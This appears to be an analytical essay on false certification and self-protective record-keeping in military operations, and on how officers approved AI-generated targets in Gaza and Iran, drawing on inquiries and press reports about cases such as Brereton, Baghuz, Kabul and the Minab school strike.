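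None of these cases shows how common false certification is. Wong and Gerras did not count how many officers had lied or how often, and they pressed for examples. Their discussions are good evidence that the practice was familiar across several ranks and posts, but poor evidence about any particular form. Malmstrom and the Nimrod came to public attention because something had already gone wrong. A careful safety case that finds a leaking pipe leads to a repair without an inquiry.

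Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites this as support for the method. He may well be right about that aircraft, but a single accident is weak evidence of how often careful safety cases find the dangers that matter. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins noted that there is little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases.

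The true rate of false certification could also be higher than the scandals suggest, since the cheating at Malmstrom came out almost by accident. A random check would give a much better estimate. If headquarters compared 100 randomly chosen certificates with what had happened and found none false, it could be fairly confident that at most about 3% of all certificates were false.

### The cost of an honest report

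The Army's false training reports had the most causes. Units had more requirements than time, they were penalized for admitting a gap, and their superiors accepted figures they did not believe. At Malmstrom the problem was mostly the penalty, because an honest score of 93 could hurt a career. The Nimrod case fits this pattern least well, since the ministry was partly deceived and many of those involved were simply too confident.

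As with false kill claims, a harsh penalty for lying does little when exposure is unlikely, and it is very unlikely when superiors ignore false reports. But an army can also reduce the harm officers suffer for reporting honestly. If admitting a gap does an officer a twentieth of the harm that an exposed lie would, lying is the better choice for the officer unless the chance of exposure is above 5 per cent. The best argument for accepting 85 per cent is that when an honest report does the officer no harm, it is the better choice however small the chance of exposure.

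A targeting cell can't copy that remedy directly. Suppose it receives 300 nominations a day and a proper review takes five minutes, so reviewing them all would take 25 hours. If its officers have 20 hours between them, they can review 240. A company can postpone a course on a minor subject, but the other 60 nominations must not become strikes just because headquarters has agreed to tolerate incomplete work. The officers need to be able to send them back unread without harming their careers, and headquarters then has to find more reviewers or accept fewer strikes. If it does neither, officers will probably sign some of the 60 without properly reviewing them.

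## How records of lethal decisions are written to protect their authors

Officers who sign without reading are usually never questioned about it. But if a raid or an air strike kills the wrong people, someone may check the file and ask what they knew, and anyone who expects this can write the record with it in mind. *Defensive documentation* means records that people write mainly to protect themselves or their unit from later blame. Some of it is lying, but much of what inquiries and reporters have found is more ordinary, and some of the writers believed what they wrote.

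### Wording that fits the rules of engagement

In 2016 the head of the Australian Army asked for an inquiry into rumours that special forces had committed war crimes in Afghanistan. Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve general, led it, and his team interviewed 423 witnesses over four years. The *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020) by the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, known as the Brereton report, found credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people, most of them prisoners, in 23 incidents. "Credible information" is a low standard, close to reasonable grounds for suspicion, and Brereton found the rumours unsubstantiated in 28 other incidents he examined in detail.

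One operational summary that the special forces sent to headquarters describes a man "displaying hostile intent by manoeuvring" against the soldiers' cordon. According to the summary, they used smoke and flares to stop him, he went on to "tactically manoeuvre" along an aqueduct, and they shot him. The account includes the details a reader would check against the rules of engagement. When village elders complained that soldiers had killed a local man, the officer who assessed the complaint concluded that the elders wanted to discredit the coalition and obtain compensation. The commanding officer added that the lack of witnesses was typical of insurgents, but a true complaint could be dismissed on the same grounds.

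The Brereton Report found that boilerplate was routine in reports of killings, and that staff embellished these reports even when a killing was lawful, to avoid questions from higher headquarters. Most of these staff officers didn't know they were hiding crimes, because the patrols had given them false accounts.

Military lawyers reviewed many of the reports and insisted that they demonstrate compliance with the rules. Brereton thought this appropriate in itself, but soldiers learned what a report had to contain and wrote it regardless of what had happened. In one case, someone also added helpful words and attributed them to a witness who had apparently never said them.

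When everyone knows the words the rules require, reviewers lose a way to find unlawful killings. Suppose that 90 of 100 killings are lawful and 10 are not. At first, patrols describe the required hostile movement in 54 of the lawful cases and 2 of the unlawful ones. A lawyer who examines only the other 44 reports will find 8 of the 10 unlawful killings. Once all 100 reports contain the phrase, it no longer helps the lawyer choose which ones to examine.

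In the Lieber Institute's *Lessons for Legal Advisors from the Brereton Report* (2021), the American army lawyer Matt Montazzoli suggests as a remedy that lawyers return a draft with comments and let its author make the changes. He reads Brereton as preferring an honest report in inexact language to a legally perfect one that misleads. He concedes that slower reviews might tempt soldiers to bypass the lawyer.

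Two other practices made the Australian reports harder to check. In one unit, staff compared intelligence reports with the operational report before sending them, to make sure they agreed. A headquarters that received both would think it had two sources when it had one. Some soldiers also carried *throwdowns*, foreign weapons or radios that they placed beside a body for the official photographs. According to Brereton, this probably began as a way to avoid questions when a man they had lawfully shot turned out to be unarmed. Later, some soldiers used throwdowns to conceal murder.

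Language that meets legal requirements can also mislead the people who use it. *Compliance Trap* (Holder 2022) examines a 2010 American strike on a convoy in Uruzgan province that killed civilians. The personnel involved described the vehicles' movements as "tactical manoeuvring" or "flanking", which helped to establish hostile intent. Holder argues that they were so busy establishing the target's legality that they stopped asking what else the scene might show. He does not claim that they knew the passengers were civilians. If he is right, legal language can weaken the decision itself as well as the record of it.

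General Angus Campbell, head of the Australian Defence Force, accepted Brereton's findings and apologised to the people of Afghanistan. Brereton had recommended that the police investigate 36 matters involving 19 people. In 2023 the police charged a former soldier with murder as a war crime, the first such charge from the affair.

### Choosing the category

A unit can also avoid most of the paperwork by putting a strike in a category that requires less. Talon Anvil was a secret American cell of about 20 people, mostly from the Army's Delta Force, that picked targets in the air war against the Islamic State. Dave Philipps, who reported on it for The New York Times, described its rules on Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*. The cell normally had to watch a target for some time to check for civilians, and then a commander, often with a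 lawyer present, approved or refused the strike. If American or allied troops were about to die, the cell could skip these steps and strike in self-defence.

By late 2018, the cell's task force was claiming self-defence for about 80 per cent of its air strikes, according to The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021). The task force mostly advised local allies and usually stayed well behind the front line. Philipps's sources said that the cell had adopted the self-defence label because commanders too often told it to wait.

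The Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022) contains a reply by Wes Bryant, a retired strike controller who later led harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian-harm centre. He points out that the standing rules of engagement allow self-defence against an imminent threat to allies and set no maximum distance for such a threat. A column of gun trucks may be miles away and still be about to attack. He adds that a self-defence strike must meet the same legal criteria as any other strike, including identifying the target and taking precautions for civilians.

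Bryant is probably right that many of the strikes fitted the category. But if distance doesn't matter and intelligence about a driver can make an ordinary car count as a threat, almost nothing in a strike log could show that the label was wrong. The label also means that fewer people examine the strike beforehand, so fewer could later contradict the cell's account. Headquarters could still measure how far each strike was from the nearest friendly troops and examine the most distant cases, though a long distance would not prove abuse.

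The evidence about consequences is mixed. Larry Lewis, an expert hired by the Pentagon, found that the civilian casualty rate in Syria rose every year that the cell operated, and reached about ten times the rate in similar operations in Afghanistan. Fighting in Syria's towns may explain part of the gap. Bryant cites a 2018 military review which found that delegating approval to lower commanders "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties", though this is different from claiming self-defence to avoid the normal process.

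CIA officers alleged that in about ten incidents the task force had struck targets knowing that civilians would die. A former task force officer told the Times that the Pentagon's inspector general had judged all of these strikes legal. The inspector general's report is secret. Philipps also described a March 2017 strike on a building in Karama, after which the drone team counted more than two dozen people dead or badly hurt and reported them at once. He gave the date and place to Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, and it replied that no such strike had happened.

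### Three disputed records from Baghuz

On 18 March 2019 the same task force called in an F-15 at Baghuz, where the Islamic State was making its last stand in Syria. The bombs killed about 80 people, and the strike was logged as self-defence. People at an air operations centre in Qatar, who had not known that a strike was coming, watched it through another drone's camera, and an analyst typed into a secure chat, "We just dropped on 50 women and children".

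Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer at the centre, ordered the crews to preserve their video and reported a possible war crime. He also warned that the task force seemed to be adding details to the strike log to justify the claim of self-defence. Gene Tate, who worked on the case for the Pentagon's inspector general, told the Times that he obtained video from several drones but could not locate the footage from the one the task force had used. He also said that in one copy of the casualty report, a task force lawyer and an operations officer had written that the law may have been broken, but that the copy from Central Command did not contain their opinion.

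Central Command gave a different account in a statement published in full in Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (2021). It said that allied Syrian fighters were in danger of being overrun and had reported the area clear of civilians. It also said that the task force's own drone had only a standard-definition camera, and that the task force did not know a better drone was overhead. The command first said that two of the bombs weighed 2,000 pounds, and later had to correct this because all of them weighed 500 pounds.

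Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin then asked General Michael Garrett for a new review. Garrett's team went through 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video. The published summary, US Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident* (2022), concludes that the ground commander broke neither the law of war nor the rules of engagement. Garrett found that several commands had missed deadlines and that nobody had taken the steps needed to close the case and include it in reports to Congress, but he found no evidence that anyone had done this to conceal the strike. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, according to PBS's *Pentagon press secretary John Kirby holds news briefing* (2022). Austin ordered officials to include Garrett's recommendations in the Pentagon's civilian-harm plan.

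A critic quoted by Common Dreams (2022) rejected the finding that reporting was delayed and said "We believe there was no reporting". The campaign group CIVIC (2022) asked for the full review, which the Pentagon had not released.

Garrett had more of the evidence than any journalist, and his conclusion about the commander may well be correct. But his summary does not mention the additions to the log, the footage Tate could not find or the missing legal opinion, so an outsider can't tell whether he explained them or gave them little weight. These omissions matter because the law judges a commander on what he reasonably believed at the time. The main evidence of that belief is the records the unit made on the day, and Korsak complained that someone was changing one of them.

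### Concerns that stayed out of the system

Doubts can also disappear because people record them where investigators are unlikely to look. Britain's public inquiry into its special forces covers detention raids in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2013, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Independent inquiry into alleged unlawful activity by UK Special Forces* (2022). Reid (2025) reports that lawyers count more than 80 suspicious deaths in that period. She expected the inquiry to take months or even years more. Its evidence so far is clearest on how the armed forces handled suspicions.

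N1466, a witness to the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, was the senior operations officer at special forces headquarters. According to the inquiry's *N1466 Evidence Summary*, he took his concerns to the director of special forces in 2011 and to the head of the military police in January 2015, but made no formal report in between. Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* explains that typed notes of the officers' concerns from 2011 went into storage. They might have stayed there if lawyers for Afghan families had not sued the government. The lawsuit led the military police to open an investigation in 2014.

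The inquiry asked Alan Pughsley, a former chief constable, to examine that investigation. In his report (Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, 2024), he wrote that senior officers clearly knew of concerns by March 2011. He found that the three-year delay damaged the investigation throughout but was not the military police's fault. He also judged the investigation poorly led and short of resources, according to the inquiry's press release, *Independent Report finds serious failings in Royal Military Police investigation*. The BBC reported in 2022 that special forces headquarters had permanently deleted an unknown amount of data from a server shortly before the military police came to copy it.

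Prosecutors found the evidence insufficient in every case the police referred to them, and the investigation closed in 2019. These outcomes are only limited evidence against the suspicions, because the delay and the gaps in the evidence made a prosecution less likely even if the suspicions were right.

### How the dead become fighters

Often nobody knows who the people killed in a strike were, so the number of civilians recorded depends on which default rule the recorder applies. At Baghuz, Central Command counted 16 fighters and 4 civilians and left about 60 people unclassified. Civilians made up 5 per cent of the 80 dead if all the unclassified people count as fighters, and 80 per cent if they count as civilians.

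American agencies have used different rules for counting civilian deaths. In 2016 the Director of National Intelligence published estimates for strikes outside war zones and counted a death as civilian when there was too little evidence that the person was a fighter. Just Security contrasts this with the Pentagon's standard, which requires evidence that a person was more likely than not a civilian. Inkstick's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation* cites anonymous officials who claimed that the military's assessment counted every adult man at Baghuz as a fighter, armed or not.

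In 2012 The New York Times reported that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a drone strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. In a 2016 statement, the administration denied having any such general rule and put civilian deaths at 64 to 116 in 473 strikes. Because the government did not publish its assessment of each strike, outsiders could not check whether analysts had classified the dead in the way it described.

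In 2015 The Intercept published leaked documents on Operation Haymaker in Afghanistan, in which American air strikes killed more than 200 people, only 35 of them the intended targets. The military recorded the others as "enemy killed in action" unless evidence emerged that they were not. Although many may have been fighters, since a commander seldom travels alone, this default made every strike look precise.

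Reports from Gaza describe practices closer to the body counts of Vietnam. In December 2024 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz quoted an officer who said the army had announced the deaths of more than 200 militants but had confirmed only ten as known Hamas members. In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence database from that May listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. The health authorities in Gaza had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. An intelligence source told the reporters that units in effect reclassified people as terrorists after killing them.

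The named fighters were 17 per cent of the dead. The true share of fighters is probably higher, because the army could not have identified all of them. Israeli officials had publicly claimed up to 20,000 fighters killed. The army told The Guardian that the figures were incorrect without saying which ones. The database is better evidence than the announcements because analysts needed a name for each entry, which made it harder to count an unknown man as a fighter.

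### Nineteen days in Kabul

Officials sometimes justify a strike in public before anyone has investigated it. On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber attacked Kabul airport during the American withdrawal. Three days later, as many as six Reaper drones followed a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Midnight's victims* (2023). A missile then destroyed the car. Central Command announced that it had stopped an imminent threat to the airport, and that large secondary explosions indicated a substantial amount of explosives in the car. On 1 September, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called it a "righteous strike".

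On 10 September The New York Times reported that the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and that the suspicious containers in his car had probably held water. A week later, Central Command admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, including up to seven children. The military now thought the secondary explosion had probably come from a gas cylinder.

The Times later obtained the military's investigation through a lawsuit. In January 2023 it reported that analysts had warned within minutes that civilians might be among the dead, and within about three hours had assessed that at least three children had died. Milley may not have seen those assessments and may have sincerely believed what he said. But once a general has publicly defended a strike, anyone below him who voices doubts about it has to contradict him.

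An Air Force review that November blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. It found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. The official account of the Kabul strike still changed within 19 days, whereas the military did not publicly acknowledge the Baghuz strike for more than two and a half years. Reporters could visit the courtyard in Kabul and find security camera footage of Ahmadi's day. At Baghuz, satellite images taken four days after the strike suggested that someone had bulldozed the site.

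### What protective records give away

A reviewer who reads records written for self-protection one at a time will often reach the wrong conclusion with too much confidence. Brereton found that higher commanders in Australia trusted operational reports and the quick inquiries based on them more than they should have. Without any reports, those commanders would at least have been aware that they lacked information about what was happening.

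But reading the same records together can expose a pattern. The BBC reported in 2020 that a British special forces officer had reviewed killings during raids in early 2011. In several reports, soldiers sent a detainee back into a building to help with a search, and he supposedly reappeared with a hidden weapon. In at least five incidents, they also recorded more deaths than weapons.

Any one of these stories could be true, but many of them together are hard to believe. If a detainee grabs a hidden weapon in 1 raid in 50, the chance of this happening in at least five of 20 independent raids is about 1 in 26,000. That figure depends on the assumed rate, and insurgents could have copied the tactic from each other, so the result would justify an investigation but not a verdict. An army also has to allow for standard phrases, since honest officers who use the same template will write similar sentences.

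Patterns become less useful once people know which ones reviewers look for. A soldier who places a pistol beside each unarmed body makes the number of weapons match the number of dead. An auditor could then search the photographs for a weapon that appears in several raids, but soldiers could defeat that check by planting each weapon only once.

Self-protection can also produce good evidence. In May 2019 Korsak wrote a memo telling his command's chief legal officer that regulations required an investigation. The British officers typed up their concerns in 2011. Whatever their motives, both documents would have protected their authors if anyone had later accused them of staying silent. An army that wants honest records should therefore make objections easy to record and hard for anyone else to remove.

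Defensive records seem better than none, provided that someone independent compares many of them with evidence their authors did not control. If reviewers read each file separately and look only for the right words, the records may do more harm than good.

### Records that help an investigator

The most useful entries are written before anyone knows how the strike turned out. An officer who writes at 9.40 that a car seems to be carrying explosives, because two men loaded heavy containers, leaves a claim that an investigator can test. If the officer writes the same sentence after a large explosion, it could be an honest memory or an inference from the explosion. Software can help by locking the time of each entry and storing later changes separately. The message typed in Qatar is similarly valuable because the analyst wrote it within moments, before anyone had settled on an account of the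 strike.

Raw sensor data is harder to shape than a summary. Brereton thought official helmet cameras might do more than any other measure to assure people that special forces used force lawfully. Soldiers' private cameras had already exposed at least one apparent war crime. But people can disagree about what a video shows. Central Command cited several armed women and at least one armed child at Baghuz, while Tate recalled seeing about two people with weapons. In Kabul, hours of live video did not prevent the mistaken strike. An investigator therefore needs the original footage as well as the unit's description of it.

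It also matters who holds the data. Tate could not find the suspected unit's own drone footage, but he did obtain video from other drones. An army could automatically send a copy of each log and video feed to a command that played no part in the strike. Secrecy makes this difficult with special forces, but both Baghuz and the British raids suggest that secret units need it most.

Approvers should record their reasons in their own words, even if the wording is clumsy. A lawyer can add a comment on whether those reasons satisfy the rules, and the system should store both. Tate could see that an opinion was missing from one copy of the Baghuz report only because another copy still contained it. If software proposed the target, the record should also include what the software showed the officer, which is often missing from records of AI-assisted strikes.

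Officers may worry that candid entries will be used against them, and some will respond by writing less. But a careful officer has something to gain from candour. Garrett cleared the commander at Baghuz because of what the commander had been told before the strike. An entry made at that time, which nobody could have altered, would have been far more convincing evidence of what he was told than a log that someone may have edited afterwards.

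## Human approval of AI-generated targets in Gaza and Iran

The armed forces that used AI to find targets in Gaza and Iran have published very few records of how people approved those targets. The evidence is mostly testimony, much of it anonymous, and official statements about who is supposed to decide.

### Twenty seconds per name

Lavender is an Israeli system that marks people in Gaza as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed it six months into the war in *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. He relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools. They said Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people.

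Abraham also pointed to a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Progressive Hub's *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign* quotes the commander complaining of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. An army that sees approval as a bottleneck has a reason to make it as short as possible.

Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the machine had chosen a name. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male, according to an extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). The armed wings have no women, so a woman's voice on the phone indicated a mistake. An officer whom Common Dreams identifies as B. said that officers made more checks at first but later needed "just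 a few seconds".

Checking the target's sex can catch only one kind of mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong, and in 20 of those cases the person on the phone is a woman. An officer who does this check perfectly will spend about five and a half hours on the list, reject 20 names and approve 80 wrong ones, including those of men who share a fighter's name or have taken over a fighter's phone. The log will show that somebody reviewed every name and rejected 2 per cent of them.

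About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then approved Lavender for general use. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the true error rate was probably between 7 and 14 per cent, so the army had a decent estimate of the list's accuracy and some reason to trust it. But the sample could not show which of the remaining names were wrong. At an error rate of 10 per cent, 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed would have had only a loose connection to a militant group or none at all. Officers would have had to examine individual cases to find them, and the testimony suggests that many treated the sample as a reason to skip that examination.

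The estimate also applied only to the kind of names Lavender was producing when staff drew the sample. One officer told Abraham that the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that Lavender then began flagging police officers and civil defence workers. After such a change, the army would have needed a new sample to update the estimate.

The 20-second figure is one officer's recollection, and nobody outside the army has measured how long reviews took. Officers who speak to a magazine that is critical of the war are probably more troubled by their work than the average officer. But they were describing their own conduct in a way that reflected badly on them, and they said they had treated the machine's output much like a human decision. Their testimony is good evidence that nominal review was common in some units early in the war, but much weaker evidence about the army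 as a whole or the later stages of the war.

### The Israeli army's account

The Israeli army rejected this description. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify each target. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army maintained that the computer's data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions.

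The two accounts conflict about what Lavender is, but less about the reviews, because the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. A database can be officially advisory and still determine whom the army bombs if the officer adds no judgment of their own. A 20-second approval could be reasonable if another analyst had already studied the intelligence on that person, but the officers said that nobody was required to do so.

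Later reporting gives the officers' account some support. The Washington Post wrote in December 2024 that people inside the Israeli military had argued over whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny. Such an argument would be unlikely if everyone had seen independent verification taking place. The Israeli database of named fighters that reporters revealed in 2025 is less useful here because it concerns who died, not how officers approved the strikes. The army could show how long the officer had the file open for each approved name and whether anyone looked at the raw intelligence, but no such figures are public.

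### A target every 173 seconds

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The system combines more than 150 data inputs, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. In a March video, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated how Maven detects a possible target and moves it into a "workflow" for commanders. Staff used to do this by hand across eight or nine systems, Lyngaas reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

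The campaign also used Anthropic's language model Claude, which helped flag potential targets, several sources told Lyngaas. The first strikes came within hours of President Trump's announcement that the government would stop using Anthropic's tools, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026).

US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Just Security describes this as ten times the number they could process before Maven. The reported total is plausible because Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the 2025 bombing of Iran, has said that Central Command built a system to strike over a thousand targets a day. However, he was praising a system he had helped create.

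Just Security reported on a June 2026 court filing in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. In it, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer declared under oath that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to workflows in Maven. These workflows helped to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". An official is unlikely to invent a number in a sworn statement. But "contributed to workflows" is vague, and would be true whether Grok had proposed the targets or only summarised documents about them.

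The average interval is easy to work out:

96 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 2,000 targets = 172.8 seconds

Each review could have taken more than three minutes, because reviewers work in parallel. If 20 reviewers together finish one target every 173 seconds, each spends almost 58 minutes per target. Four officers each working 12 hours a day for the four days would have nearly six minutes per target. If a proper review takes an hour, because someone has to request a new photograph and examine it, the 2,000 targets would need about 42 officers working the same hours. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets, so the interval is compatible with both careful and careless work.

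Staff had also prepared many of the targets before the war, since bases and missile sites don't move. If 1,500 of the 2,000 were ready in advance, the other 500 would have arrived every eleven and a half minutes on average.

The interval is more informative about steps that a single person has to perform. If one commander approved all 2,000 targets one at a time and slept eight hours a night, the average approval took at most 115 seconds. That might be enough for a commander who trusts the staff's work and is mainly looking for anything unusual, but not for one who wants to check the work again. The commander would therefore depend on earlier reviews, and the last review of a target prepared in peacetime may be years old.

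### The school in Minab

American databases listed a site in Minab, in southern Iran, as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility. On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school, which stood on land that was once part of the military compound. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Other counts differ, and the prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*.

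The missiles were almost certainly American, although the Trump administration had still not admitted it by October. An initial military inquiry found in March that US forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate.

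The building looked like a school long before the strike. Commercial satellite images show walls separating it from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. Officials told Bloomberg that an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The officials said analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody updated the database.

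The New York Times reported that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal. This is puzzling, because images from 2019 should have shown the school if commercial ones from 2018 did. Perhaps the military's images were older than reported or less detailed than the commercial ones, or nobody recognised what was in them.

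Reports also differ on whether the people behind the strike had any warning. In the summer, Just Security cited reporting that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. In later accounts based on Bloomberg's investigation, the analyst's note never reached the people who prepared the target. Both could be true, because a general warning that an entry is old is different from a note describing changes at the site. The failures would differ, however, because a commander who ignores a warning passes up a chance to exercise control, while one whose file shows no sign of trouble approves the strike uninformed, and might do so even after an hour of reading.

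AI's role is less certain than the database's. Officials said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is "not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target.

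If the officials are right, the staff took the absence of a warning as proof that somebody had checked the age of the intelligence, although the software did not check it. This automation bias resembles the errors of omission in the flight experiments. An army could reduce the risk by displaying which checks nobody has performed. A line on the screen giving 2019 as the date of the newest image would be harder to misread than the absence of a warning.

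In March, well before the Bloomberg investigation, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people for the strike. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that he also described targeting as a career that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, one he could barely find people for even in 2017. Officials also cited cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

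It seems right to blame people for the outdated entry, since they had years to correct it. But faster software adds to the risk, because it lets an army use more of its old entries in a day without giving anyone more time to check them. If one entry in 500 is badly out of date, an army that strikes 100 targets a day will hit such a site about every five days. At 1,000 targets a day, it will hit about two such sites daily, even if the software works perfectly and the reviewers are as careful as before.

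The full investigation, which began in March, remains unpublished, so its findings about AI are known only from officials' accounts. Officials told Bloomberg in October that it had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon insisted that it was ongoing. Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released before the midterm elections on 3 November. On 22 November, the causes of the strike were still officially unexplained, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item.

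The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, so officials who want to delay publication could keep the investigation open without missing the deadline. A fixed calendar date would be harder to get around.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

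*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, revealed another mistake during the same war, which officials stopped shortly before US forces acted on it. An intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely and found that the report was wrong.

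According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

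The second use may have been more dangerous because officers received a document in a format they had learned to trust, and apparently found out only later that AI had helped to produce it. Had they been given a chatbot's answer directly, they might have asked what it was based on. If they had relied on the document to approve the boarding, the record would have shown a decision based on an official intelligence report.

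People caught the mistake, which suggests that a human check can still help after a machine has supplied the answer. How often it would help is less clear. Boarding a Chinese ship could have started a war with a nuclear power, so officials had an exceptional reason to look again. An ordinary warehouse among the day's thousand targets might never get a second look. The published accounts also don't explain why officials re-examined the report, so it is hard to know whether the military's procedures worked or the officials were lucky.

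The account depends on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command answered CNN's questions. One source said similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Intelligence officials also said AI puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster. There is no single standard for checking the tools' output, and one source told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties, as Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reported.

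### "Humans make decisions"

The Pentagon responds to concerns about AI targeting by saying that people remain in charge. Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we follow the law and humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions". Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the Iran campaign as head of Central Command, likewise said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

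These statements may well be true, since nothing published about the Minab strike suggests that software approved the target or launched the missiles by itself. But the statements concern who had the authority to decide, not how carefully anyone used it.

A Pentagon official also told Lyngaas that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not necessarily mean that a human approves every attack.

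Defenders of current practice argue more persuasively that targeting remains a command process whatever software it uses. They say it is a mistake to judge human control by the seconds before the last click, because analysts, lawyers and other staff exercise most of the judgment earlier. They also say responsibility remains clear. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to America's most senior military officer, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including the output of any AI system.

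The argument is right that the final click is a poor measure of the whole process, but how much protection the earlier steps provide depends on whether they are independent. Suppose five people review a target and each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing an error. If they miss errors independently, only about 3 per cent of errors get past all five. If all five rely on the same database entry, they will tend to miss the same errors, and in the worst case half get through, as they would with one reviewer. At Minab, the outdated entry could mislead everyone who relied on it. A command process therefore adds the most protection when at least one person must check evidence from another source, such as a new image of the site.

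Corn's legal test also does not measure control. A commander may reasonably rely on a file that every specialist has approved, and so break no law, even if nobody involved was in a position to notice the school. An inquiry that cleared the commander would therefore not show that the approval process had worked.

In September, witnesses at a congressional hearing also told lawmakers that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An approval button lets a person stop a strike, but to show that the person also had control, the Pentagon would need evidence that approvers had enough information to recognise a bad target and that they sometimes refused one. Lawmakers who wrote to the Pentagon about Minab asked whether a human had verified the accuracy of the target,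 Military Times reported.

### Strikes with no record of AI use

The Pentagon was reportedly unable to say whether AI had played a role in one strike in 2024. US forces had been using Maven in targeting for years by then. They used it in the 2019 operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, according to a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, cited by Just Security.

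The missing answer is not evidence that AI caused a mistake in 2024. Nobody may have designed the records to include this information, or it may be in a classified system that the press office could not search. But without a reliable answer for each strike, the Pentagon can't test its claim that AI makes targeting more accurate.

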